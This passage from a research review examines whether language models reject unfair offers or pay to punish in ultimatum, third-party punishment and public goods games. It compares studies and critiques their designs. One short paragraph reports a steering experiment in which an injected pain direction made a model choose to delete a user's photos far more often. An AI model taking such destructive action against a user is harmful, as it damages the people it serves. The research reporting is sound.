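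The falling thresholds are just as odd. Any responder that values its own points, whether selfish, fair-minded, vengeful or spiteful, should demand more when rejecting an offer earns it 40 points than when rejecting earns nothing. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B demanded less. Bin Tareaf also counts Qwen2.5-7B as falling short of the required threshold, although a responder that accepted every offer of 40 or more and rejected every lower one would lose no points, since accepting and rejecting an offer of 40 earn the same. Its choices were presumably noisier than a single threshold can show.

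### Why an overall rejection rate misleads

An overall rejection rate would not have shown most of these differences. When rejecting an offer gives the responder 40 points, a responder that maximises its points rejects six of the nine offers, which is the same rate as a model that ignores the offers and rejects two times in three.

The rejection rate also depends on how much the proposer offers. Bin Tareaf's human benchmark, an overall rejection rate of 16 percent, comes from games in which people offer 40 percent of the sum on average. His models' average offers ranged from 20 to 60 points. Qwen2.5-7B, which offered 60, would rarely receive a low offer when playing against a copy of itself. Its rejection rate would then be low because it makes generous offers, regardless of the smallest offer it would accept.

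Scoring every choice against the payoffs is of limited help. In the altered game, a model that always rejects makes the right choice on six of the nine offers, if accepting 40 counts as right, and scores 0.67, above the median of 0.61. A model that rejects offers up to 30 and accepts the rest gets seven right and scores 0.78. That is above the 0.70 cutoff Bin Tareaf uses to classify behaviour as following the payoffs, even though a model with this threshold in both versions would have ignored the change in payoffs. He warns that rejecting almost everything can produce a high score and relies on the thresholds instead. The choices at 33 and 37 are the most informative.

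### Following payoffs is different from punishing

The altered game tests whether a model works out which choice earns it more. A model that rejects 30 to receive 40 loses nothing by rejecting, so R1-Distill's result shows that it responds to payoffs, but not that it would accept a loss to punish an unfair offer.

The result may even count against such a taste. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, the Fehr–Schmidt formula implies that a responder with a = 1 and b = 0.25 would reject offers below about 43 points, because accepting 40 leaves it 20 points behind. A responder with a spite weight of 0.5 would reject offers below 60, which includes every offer on the schedule. R1-Distill accepted 40, as a selfish responder might.

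Only the ordinary game can provide evidence of costly rejection. In that game, Qwen3-14B had a threshold of 25 and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had thresholds of 33, so all three models gave up points. Qwen2.5-7B's two thresholds, 33 and 40, could fit an inequity-averse responder with a = 1 and b = 0.5, but this is only a possibility because it rests on one model and widely spaced offers.

It is also unclear how much of R1-Distill's success comes from reasoning, because it was the only reasoning model in the set and Bin Tareaf had switched off the Qwen3 models' optional deliberation mode. Running those models again with the mode on would be an easy check. He deposited his analysis plan about three hours before the first run, but the cut-offs he lists as fixed in advance cover three other games, not this one.

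The order of the options could also affect how models respond. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the actions in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. The responder task in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) lists "Accept" before "Reject", as many such prompts do. A model that favours whichever option comes first would seem tolerant of unfairness in that task, but punitive if "Reject" were listed first.

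### Turning thresholds into preferences

Other researchers convert a threshold into a measure (*a*) of how much a model dislikes unfairness. Corazzini and colleagues estimate *a* at 0.454 for Gemma-7B, below the 0.6 to 1.0 that they give as typical of people. They conclude that language models penalise unfairness, but less strongly than people do.

But Gemma-7B accepted nearly every offer, so each pot gives only an upper limit on a, its aversion to unfairness. The limit is 1 for a pot of 3 units, 0.5 for a pot of 4, and 0.125 for a pot of 10. If researchers treat these limits as measurements and average them, they will find a moderate aversion even in a responder that never rejects an offer. Only the larger pots give limits low enough to show that the aversion is small.

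Corazzini and colleagues also told the model that it was a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. The average threshold was about 1.52 units for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. This difference is much smaller than the one in the earlier experiment with text-davinci-002, where the simulated women demanded more than the men. Neither result supports a general claim about gender and rejection in language models.

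*BehaviorBench* (2026) asks a model directly for the smallest share of $100 it would accept. The question assumes that the model would reject offers below some amount. Qwen3-8B never rejected an offer in Bin Tareaf's games, but it could presumably still name a minimum. A stated minimum is therefore useful only alongside the model's actual decisions on offers above and below it.

### Sadness and disgust

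People reject unfair offers more often when they are sad, and more often still when they are disgusted. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. It used pots of $5 to $15 and every whole-dollar offer below half the pot, for a total of 47 splits. The rules and the question were in neutral language, and some versions also told the model to maximise its payoff.

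They induced an emotion either by describing it in the prompt, through a persona or a short scene, or by adding a vector representing it to the model's internal activations. These activations are the numbers the model computes while processing text. Descriptions in the prompt tended to produce calm reasoning about how a sad person would choose, while the vectors changed the tone of the reasoning itself.

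Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, rejected more unfair offers under both sadness and disgust. Most of the other models, which included Qwen3-8B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two versions of Olmo3-7B, shifted in the same direction. The exception was the instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B, whose shifts were weaker or opposite to the human pattern. In a separate test with gambles, that model chose mostly based on the order in which the options were listed, so it may not have been responding properly to the ultimatum game either.

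Tak and colleagues suggest that the agreement with people may come from the training text, which often describes the ultimatum game and the effects of emotion on it. In their tests on welfare payments, many of the models recommended more help for those in need when the researchers induced anger, whereas angry people recommend less. This difference is consistent with memory explaining the ultimatum results but doesn't prove it, because the induced "anger" may have been closer to moral outrage.

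All 47 offers were unfair, so the experiment cannot show whether sadness makes a model harsher towards unfair proposers or more likely to refuse things in general. It may be the latter, since Qwen3-4B declined practically every gamble, however good the odds, when the prompt described even mild fear. Adding even splits and generous offers would distinguish these explanations, because a model that punishes unfairness should still accept them.

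Tak and colleagues show that a model's rejection rate can change with an emotional cue while the offers stay the same. A single measurement under a neutral prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in a heated negotiation. They did not test anger in the ultimatum game, though Fehr and Gächter attributed costly punishment in people to that emotion.

### Larger models with assigned attitudes

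Yadav and colleagues tested more capable models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, but assigned them attitudes and allowed several rounds of offers, so the acceptance rate measures how often the two sides reached any deal.

Across the six models, two fair agents always reached a deal, and two greedy agents did so in 93.7 percent of games. GPT-4o responders told to be fair always reached a deal with greedy proposers. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences keeps models from fully acting out extreme attitudes. The two greedy agents may also have settled out of self-interest, because a deal in the last round is worth more than nothing. These games provide little evidence about whether GPT-4o or o3-mini would reject a single final offer if not assigned an attitude.

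### Rejecting on someone else's behalf

When a model negotiates for a person, the person bears the cost of a rejection. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked a representative sample of 1,505 people in the United States how socially appropriate it is for a model to reject an offer on a person's behalf. Participants rated the rejection of each offer, which ranged from 0 to 10 out of 10. They earned a bonus for choosing the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people believe others consider appropriate.

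Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to tolerate rejection by a model less than rejection by a person. The ratings showed no significant difference, either overall or for any single offer after correction for multiple tests. For offers of 0 to 2, people rated the model's rejection about 0.1 lower than a person's on a scale from −1 to 1, so they may object mildly to models punishing the lowest offers.

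When the responder was a person, people thought it more appropriate to reject an offer that a model had made on someone's behalf than the same offer from a person, but only when the offer gave the responder 6 or more out of 10. For low offers, the type of proposer made no significant difference.

The survey suggests that people would not generally condemn a model for rejecting an unfair offer. It did not cover whether they would want their own agent to do so with their own money, and someone who finds a rejection appropriate may still prefer the money.

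### What a rejection shows about a disposition

The threshold below which a model rejects offers in the standard game can't show whether the model dislikes unfairness or is repeating a learned pattern, because the human threshold is also in its training text. Checking whether the model recognises the game doesn't help much, since a model that fails to identify the experiment may still have memorised the pattern. Bin Tareaf asked his models outside the game whether they could name the experiment from its instructions, and their answers predicted none of the behaviour he measured. Presumably a model can learn to reject low offers without connecting that habit to the game's name, or know the name without having the habit.

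A model that rejects offers because it learned a script for the ultimatum game can still destroy real money, but distinguishing such a script from an aversion to unfairness helps predict what the model will do elsewhere. An aversion to unfairness should carry over to a dispute about rent or a software contract, whereas a script tied to proposers, responders and 100 points might not. Nearly all the results so far come from prompts that closely resemble the textbook game, so they give little basis for predicting what the same models would do in other negotiations.

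Reasoning models may reject fewer offers when rejection is costly. Bin Tareaf's result for R1-Distill suggests this, and Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B chose between gambles almost exactly by expected value when it reasoned first. But they found that reasoning also made models more responsive to induced emotion, so a reasoning model might accept low offers under a neutral prompt and reject them once the conversation turns hostile.

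None of these results comes from a frontier model released in 2026. The most capable models with responder data here are GPT-4o and o3-mini, and their rejections were mostly moves in a longer negotiation. Bin Tareaf's schedule of offers would be cheap to run on current systems, and its ordinary version is the most relevant to costly punishment. If a model rejects an offer of 33 but accepts 45 in that version, and does the same in an unfamiliar story with the options in either order, that would be much better evidence of a willingness to pay for fairness than any of the thresholds above.

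## Do language models pay to punish a single unfair act?

Most of the models tested pay to punish a single unfair act, at least as observers. When one player treats another unfairly and the model can pay to fine the offender, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 do so almost every time. They punish less consistently when they are the victims. These games are easier to interpret than the ultimatum game, because the fine is a separate purchase and there is no offer to bargain over.

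### Punishing a 16 to 14 split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people. Two players have jointly earned 30 points, and one of them divides the points, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points can accept the division or pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player keeps their share either way. Each observer plays 60 rounds with a new pair every time, so punishing cannot bring a later gain. The cost of punishing varies by round from 0 to 9 points. It is zero in one round in ten, and those rounds do not measure costly punishment.

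The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model was used to create 1,017 agents, and each agent received the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one of the 1,017 people in the main experiment.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The published odds ratio for DeepSeek-V3 is 8.4, but the regression coefficient beside it implies a ratio of about 90 million. A coefficient that large usually means a group's choices hardly varied.

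People punished more as the split became more unequal. They punished less as the price rose, even though a point was worth only 0.01 yuan and the most expensive fine cost about one US cent. The models accepted an even split, punished at a high rate once the split reached 16 to 14, and stayed at about that rate up to 20 to 10. They also responded less to cost than people did, though the reasoning models were more sensitive to it than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing cost more.

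Spite does not easily explain the jump at the 16 to 14 split. An observer with a spite weight of 0.5 would pay up to 7 points to erase the divider's 16, and just as much to erase the divider's 15 after an even split.

Inequity aversion does not predict a jump either. The observer starts with less than both players in nearly every round. If the recipient has r points and punishing costs c, the Fehr–Schmidt formula for three players gives

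change in utility from punishing = −c + a × (20 − r − c)/2 − b × (10 − c)/2

Only the middle term can be positive, so however large a is, the observer punishes only if c is below 20 − r. That limit rises gradually with inequality, from 5 points for an even split to 6 for a 16 to 14 split and 10 for a 20 to 10 split. But Liu and colleagues found that the models tended to punish even when the cost was high and the inequality small. A rule such as "punish any uneven split" fits this better, and they also suggest that the models follow a learned rule and adjust it little to circumstances.

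Zhou, Wang and colleagues ran nearly the same game with 104 agents per model and 54 people in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 as *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*. They report in the abstract that agents respond systematically to the size of the inequity and the cost of enforcement, but the results for individual models are less uniform.

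GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 accepted fair splits and punished unfair ones, and punished very unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the cost of punishing. Llama-3-8B punished often, but its choices varied less with the split and the cost. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished, whatever the split or the cost.

The two studies share two authors, so their agreement about DeepSeek-V3 is not fully independent. They disagree about GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues found that its average punishment rate was close to the human rate, whereas Liu and colleagues found that its odds of punishing were far higher than those of humans. Differences in model versions, prompts and human samples may all have contributed.

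### What asking about emotion changes

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked each agent to rate how positive or negative its emotion was, and how intense, before and after choosing. Both scales ran from −100 to 100. More negative reported emotion went with more punishment, and the link was much stronger in o3-mini (partial correlation −0.73) and DeepSeek-R1 (−0.62) than in people (−0.19).

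Liu and colleagues also ran the game without the rating to test whether asking for it affects the choice to punish. Asking roughly doubled the odds that a person would punish, and the effect on o3-mini was similar. The regression coefficients imply that asking multiplied the odds by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5.

This shows that the question changes what the models do, but not that they feel anger. When a model writes "−60" before choosing, that number becomes part of the text it continues from. Human writing often describes angry people punishing others, so a model trained on it should be more likely to punish after a negative rating, whether or not it has any state resembling anger. An association inherited from training text would produce the same result, because the question brings emotion into the prompt, though Liu and colleagues argue that the manipulation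 rules out such an association.

Another possibility is that any extra question would have had some effect. Liu and colleagues tested this in people by having a separate group solve simple sums and click the answers on the same kind of grid. These participants did not punish more than before. The paper reports no such control for the models, but they could easily be given the same sums. An experimenter could also insert a positive rating after an unfair split. If punishment then fell, the rating would be influencing the choice, since the split had not changed.

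Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, distinguish between describing pain in detail and being motivated by it. They told models that the option with the most points carried a pain penalty, and checked whether the models gave up points to avoid it. Llama 3.1-405B showed some graded sensitivity to the stated pain. Measuring choices is better than relying on ratings, but the pain was still only stated in the prompt.

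*The Pain Axis* (2026) tests a model's internal activations more directly, by adding a direction that represents pain to those of Qwen 2.5 32B. This raised how often the model chose to delete a user's photos instead of doing nothing from 0 to 75 percent, compared with 3 percent for a fear direction and 13 percent for a random one. Nobody had wronged the model, so this was not punishment, but the same method could test whether an anger direction raises punishment in Liu and colleagues' game without any rating in the text. That test would also need a random direction as a control, because random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 9 to 41 percent.

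### Victims and observers

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested direct and third-party punishment separately. In both games, the model must give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

In the direct game, two players start with 100 points each. Each can give 50 to the other, and the experimenter doubles any gift. The prompt describes a round in which the model gave and its partner did not, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. In the third-party game, three players start with 100 points each. One player takes from another, gaining 30 points while the victim loses 50. The model, as the third player, can then remove exactly the 30 points the offender gained.

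Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model, without personas. The table's last column gives the number of times each model cooperated in a separate prisoner's dilemma, where it could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive double.

| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as observer | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | 95 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 | 16 |
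| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 | 0 |

As victims, the reasoning models in all three families punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts. As observers, o1 and Gemini Thinking also punished less, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise punished less as a victim and more as an observer when its extended thinking was on. Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four families, but it did not consistently reduce punishment.

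Punishing others is also weak evidence of how a model itself behaves. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet in 79 of 100 games it punished a partner for withholding a gift. R1 probably would not have made the gift that the prompt described it as making.

GPT-4o reverses the usual human pattern. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports that people punish less often, and spend less on punishment, as third parties than as victims. Inequity aversion also predicts more punishment by victims here. A victim with 50 points whose partner has 200 should pay for the fine if a is above 0.25, while an observer who doesn't mind being ahead should pay only if a is above 0.5.

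GPT-4o's reversal may be due to the two prompts describing different wrongs. The partner in the direct game only fails to give, whereas the offender in the third-party game takes points and destroys some of them. Running both games with the same wrong would show whether GPT-4o is more willing to punish on someone else's behalf.

Li and Shirado also asked for the lowest offer each model would accept in an ultimatum game over 100 points. A player who pays 6 to remove 30 because it puts a fixed value on lowering the other player's payoff, or has a fixed dislike of being behind, should reject offers below about 17. DeepSeek-R1's average minimum of 22 fits this. DeepSeek-V3 asked for only 10 and the two Gemini models for 8 or 9, although all three usually punished when they were the victims. Retaliation could explain the difference, because in the direct game the model is told that it has just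 made a gift and received nothing back. The models may also have punished to deter future unfairness, since the prompts describe future interaction as uncertain.

### Personas that stop GPT-4o from punishing

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tried to reproduce a human experiment in which people trusted those who had punished selfishness. In the first stage, a player with $10 gives nothing to a partner, and an observer can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. In the second stage, a new player decides how much to entrust to the observer, the experimenter triples that amount, and the observer decides how much to return.

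Without a persona, every GPT-4o agent punished, even at a temperature of 1.0. Cross and colleagues then gave each agent a name, age, job, background, personality and tendency to cooperate. They also asked how it balanced fairness against maximising its own payoff. The personas included an altruistic non-profit director, a game theory researcher, a mediator who looks for solutions that suit everyone, and a ruthless executive interested only in personal gain.

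When agents were given personas and prompted to consider the other player's character, 64.8 percent punished if the next player would learn of it, and 48.9 percent did so if the decision stayed private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic moral motivation. They offer this as a prediction about people that they had not yet tested.

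The 48.9 percent is less meaningful as a measurement of GPT-4o because it depends on which characters the researchers wrote. Adding more ruthless executives would presumably lower it. The private condition measures how often GPT-4o has the characters punish when nobody will know.

Personas may also have made behaviour more consistent between the two stages. Agents that had punished returned 55 percent of the money they controlled, compared with 45 percent for those that had not. The figures for people were 45 and 37 percent. A persona that values fairness gives an agent a reason both to punish and to return money. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 had no persona in Li and Shirado's games, and it punished without cooperating.

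### Does the prompt invite the punishment?

GPT-4o punishes nearly every time without a persona, so personas cannot be the reason it punishes. Liu and colleagues also ran their four models without personas, and found that personas brought the agents' emotional responses and choices closer to people's. The personas included a score for how strongly the person reacts to injustice, so they could still have encouraged some agents to punish and discouraged others.

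A stronger objection is that a prompt offering only "remove 30 points" or "do nothing" suggests that the model is supposed to punish. Liu and colleagues' game helps test this, because the models could also punish even splits and mostly did not. Li and Shirado's punishment games have no comparable case in which the other player behaved well.

Punishing and cooperating were always Option A, so a model could appear to punish just by preferring the first option. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini Thinking usually punished but rarely cooperated, so they weren't simply choosing the first option. Neither was GPT-4o, which chose the second option in 87 of 100 games as a victim. But Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96 times out of 100 in every two-option game, so its perfect punishment rates may reflect only a preference for the first option.

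Zhou and colleagues' prompt is more suggestive. It calls the agent "the judge" and describes every uneven split as "not absolutely fair". The agent must also give an emotion rating before choosing, a step that raised punishment in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The sample answer included to show the correct format is a choice to punish. Because the prompt sorts splits into two classes, it could also encourage a jump in punishment instead of a gradual rise. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished under the same instructions, so the prompt doesn't force a model to punish, but it may have raised the other models' rates.

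None of these games lets an observer help the victim rather than punish the offender. *Punish the Perpetrator or Compensate the Victim?* examines both responses in people. In Liu and colleagues' version, an observer who objects to a 16 to 14 split can respond only by destroying all 16 of the divider's points. Giving the recipient 2 points would make the split even, and a model that favors fair splits might choose that option. Experimenters could also offer a small fine or a written complaint, and change the name of the sanction, as Teo did in a group game.

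### Models from 2026

The newest model in these four studies is the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Frontier models released in 2026 appear to have no published results from one-shot games with paid punishment. The older results may not apply to them, because *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found large differences between providers and generations. Cooperation across its 25 models ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the DeepSeek models show that cooperation is a poor predictor of punishment.

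*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) comes close to testing whether models pay to punish a single unfair act. It includes a costly punishment game, one of five games about forgiveness. The model and another agent each receive $25 from a pool that they should share equally, and the other agent takes an extra $15. The paper's method steers models by changing their internal activations, which could be used to test the influence of character without writing a persona into the prompt.

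In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models could send up to 30 cents to someone they had read about. Claude always sent nothing to a person who had judged others by statistical base rates and 15 cents to one who had treated others as equal. GPT-4o consistently sent 15 cents to both. Claude's sharp switch resembles the jump at 16 to 14, but it is not costly punishment because a sender who withholds money keeps it.

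Newer open-weight models do not all buy punishment when they have the chance. In Bin Tareaf's repeated group games, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never did.

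## Does punishment keep contributions up in groups of language models?

In human groups, the option to punish usually raises contributions to a public good. Language models show little sign of the same effect. Some contribute generously in groups that allow punishment, but they mostly reward one another rather than punish. When Bin Tareaf ran nine models with and without the option to punish, four of them had lower final contributions with it.

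### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to put in that group's pot. Agents had another 20 tokens for a second stage, when those in the sanctioning group could spend them on rewards, which cost 1 token and gave the target 1, or on punishments, which cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. Agents kept whatever they did not spend. If nobody punished, each agent earned 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed all 20 tokens from the first stage, and 40 when nobody contributed.

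The last column of the table is calculated from the published payoffs, as explained below. Free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riding | Tokens lost to punishment, per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 4.4 |
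| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 1.9 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 3.4 |

The four models without reasoning training never free-rode, and Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did. The reasoning models contributed less. Cooperation among o1-mini agents eventually collapsed, and they spent most rounds in the group without sanctions. When they explained their choice of group, they often mentioned avoiding risk (37 percent of justifications) or complexity (27 percent). One agent then reasoned that it would do best by contributing nothing, because nobody in the group without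 sanctions could make the others contribute.

At its low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini contributed around 10 tokens almost regardless of what happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting swung between cooperating and free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the other models five times each but could afford only one run of each of these two, since each o1-preview run cost $55. A second run might have gone quite differently. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so it's hard to say whether reasoning training in general causes free riding.

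### How much the models punished

Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. But a low ratio of punishments to rewards does not mean that there was little punishment. The payoffs give a rough estimate of the amount. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens: the one that the punisher pays and the three that the target loses. Without punishment, the average payoff in a round would be

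40 + 0.6 × average contribution

Any shortfall from this amount was lost to punishment. For Llama-3.3-70B, the formula gives 51.2 tokens, but the agents earned 46.8, and the difference of 4.4 implies about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round. These estimates are approximate, partly because the published averages and totals do not always agree. For o3-mini at the medium setting, they differ by about 1.5 tokens a round.

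At a punishment-to-reward ratio of 0.06, 1.1 punishment tokens imply about 18 reward tokens per agent, nearly the whole second-stage budget. Rewards on that scale could have kept contributions up without any punishment. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens, but it would lose about 18 if the others rewarded only contributors. The averages don't show whether Llama's agents withheld rewards from low contributors. They do suggest that second-order free riding, in which an agent contributes and collects rewards but gives none, was rare, because most agents evidently gave a lot.

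Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that the preference for rewards raises doubts about whether language models understand deterrence. That may not follow, because an agent that expects to lose 18 tokens in rewards has as much reason to contribute as one that expects a fine of 18. Llama's agents may also have punished enough to deter free riding. At 1.1 tokens each, seven agents spend nearly eight tokens a round, and six tokens are enough to deter one free rider. However, Llama's payoffs varied widely, so a single run with heavy punishment could account for much of the total.

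GPT-4o contributed nearly 14 tokens a round with almost no punishment. At the medium setting, o3-mini joined the sanctioning group every time and lost about 5 tokens per agent per round to punishment, but contributed only 11. Punishment could also leave a group worse off than if nobody had cooperated. At the high setting, o3-mini's agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned only 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if none of them had contributed or paid to punish.

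### Weakening the punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the strength and cost of punishment. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.8 tokens on average when each punishment token removed 1 token from the target instead of 3, and 18.5 when punishing cost 3 tokens instead of 1. Both averages were close to the original result. If the threat of punishment had been keeping contributions up, they should have fallen in both tests. The results therefore suggest that it wasn't, although each test was a single run.

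The agents' own explanations fit this, though such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acted. GPT-4o sorted the agents' justifications into categories. In the four models without reasoning training, only 13.5 percent of the justifications for contributions mentioned avoiding punishment or retaliation, while 91.5 percent mentioned encouraging cooperation, which doesn't suggest that the agents contributed mainly to avoid fines. Fear of retaliation may also have held back punishment, because it came up in 31 percent of these models' justifications for their sanctions.

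These results don't measure how much the models would have contributed if nobody could impose sanctions. The agents chose their own groups, so those most willing to contribute may also have been the most willing to join the sanctioning group. To measure the effect of sanctions, researchers would need to assign agents to groups with and without sanctions.

### When agents can only punish

Bin Tareaf made that comparison in August 2026. Four copies of a model, each with 20 points a round, played the public goods game under the same rules Herrmann and colleagues used with people. In one condition they could only contribute, and in the other they could also spend points to punish one another, with each point spent taking three from the target.

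Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 percent of runs, each spending a median of 2.5 points per round. At that rate, an agent loses an average of 10 points per round, 2.5 spent on punishing others and 7.5 in fines. Full cooperation earns each agent only 12 points more than no cooperation, so punishment would cancel most of the gain even if everyone contributed everything.

Bin Tareaf could compare final-round contributions with and without punishment for nine models. In four of them, contributions were lower with punishment, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never bought punishment, and their contributions did not change. They are probably missing from the nine because Bin Tareaf excluded comparisons in which nothing varied. R1-Distill had too few runs to be included.

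The result is the reverse of what people usually do. Punishment helps human groups because their contributions tend to decline without it, but most of these models' contributions did not decline. Of the 11 models with enough runs, seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. By the end, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B were all contributing at least 97 percent of their points, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve, since its contributions fell from 15 percent to zero.

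### Why heavy punishers may have contributed less

Among the 11 models, those that spent more on punishment had larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of these models respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. The correlation does not establish this, because falling contributions can also cause punishment. When some agents start to hold back, the others have more free riding to punish, so they spend more even if the fines have no effect.

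Some models may also buy many fines and contribute erratically because they don't follow the logic of the game, without either behavior causing the other. Several of these models also had trouble with the logic of the ultimatum game.

The models also differed in how far their contributions could fall. Gemma2-9B contributed 99 percent of its points in the last round without punishment, while Qwen3-32B contributed nothing and could not fall any further. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B strengthen the correlation because they neither spent anything nor changed their contributions, but the correlation among the other nine models would still be about −0.7, assuming no model's contributions rose.

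Comparing the two conditions gives better evidence of cause, because Bin Tareaf changed only whether agents could punish. The comparison suggests that adding the option to punish lowered contributions in four models, but it isn't evidence that receiving fines lowered them. Explaining the option also changes the prompt, and some of these models are very sensitive to how information is presented. For example, presenting the agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 percent of the endowment.

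First-round contributions would help separate these explanations, because no agent has been fined yet. If contributions are already lower when agents can punish, either the wording or the prospect of punishment is enough to lower them. An experimenter could test the effect of a fine itself by fining agents at random and comparing what the fined and unfined agents contribute in the next round.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

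Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found high contributions in groups that allowed sanctions, while Bin Tareaf found that punishment lowered contributions in some models. Both findings can be true, because contributions in the groups with sanctions might have been just as high without them. The experiments also differed in other ways.

| | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Bin Tareaf |
|---|---|---|
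| Group | 7 agents, 15 rounds | 4 agents, 10 rounds |
| Can agents avoid sanctions? | Yes, by choosing the other group | No |
| Rewards | Yes, 1 token for 1 token | None described |
| Separate budget for sanctions | 20 tokens a round | None described |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, o1 and o3-mini models | Twelve open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters |
| Same game without sanctions | No | Yes |

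The availability of rewards is probably the most important difference. A prompt that describes a second stage may encourage a model to act in it, and a model that can only punish cannot act without reducing the group's earnings, whereas one that can give rewards can. But the option to reward does not always prevent heavy punishment. o3-mini's payoffs at the high setting imply about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round, close to Bin Tareaf's median of 2.5 points.

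The effect of the separate budget is harder to assess. A selfish agent should treat tokens from it like any others, because it keeps what it doesn't spend. But a language model might read a budget of 20 tokens for sanctions as an instruction to spend them. That would increase both rewards and punishments, so it can't explain why most of the models preferred rewards. Without a separate budget, an agent that plans to punish might hold back points it would otherwise contribute, which could explain part of the fall in Bin Tareaf's groups.

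No model appears in both experiments. Neither included a frontier model from 2026, and Bin Tareaf cautions that his results do not establish how frontier models behave. A useful next step would be to run Llama-3.3-70B in Bin Tareaf's game, once with punishment only and once with both punishment and rewards. If it punished heavily only when it could not reward, that would explain much of the difference between the two experiments.

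### Fishing from a shared lake

A shared resource creates a similar dilemma, except that the agents cooperate by taking less. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten villagers who fish from one lake. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish. The remaining fish then reproduce, adding the most new fish when their population is half of what the lake can support. Each agent needs to eat a fixed amount every round, so it can starve if it fishes too little.

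After fishing, each agent sees how some of the others have done and can punish one for breaking its own standards or the community's rule. The agents also propose and vote on that rule in ordinary language. A run ends when the fish run out, when an agent starves, or after 50 rounds. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-32B.

In the version for the May 2026 AAMAS conference, Gupta and colleagues write that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different language models. But they switched punishment off only in simulations with rule-based agents, which follow fixed formulas. Those agents overfished sooner when punishment stopped in round 15. With GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, they removed the vote and the information about more successful villagers, but not punishment.

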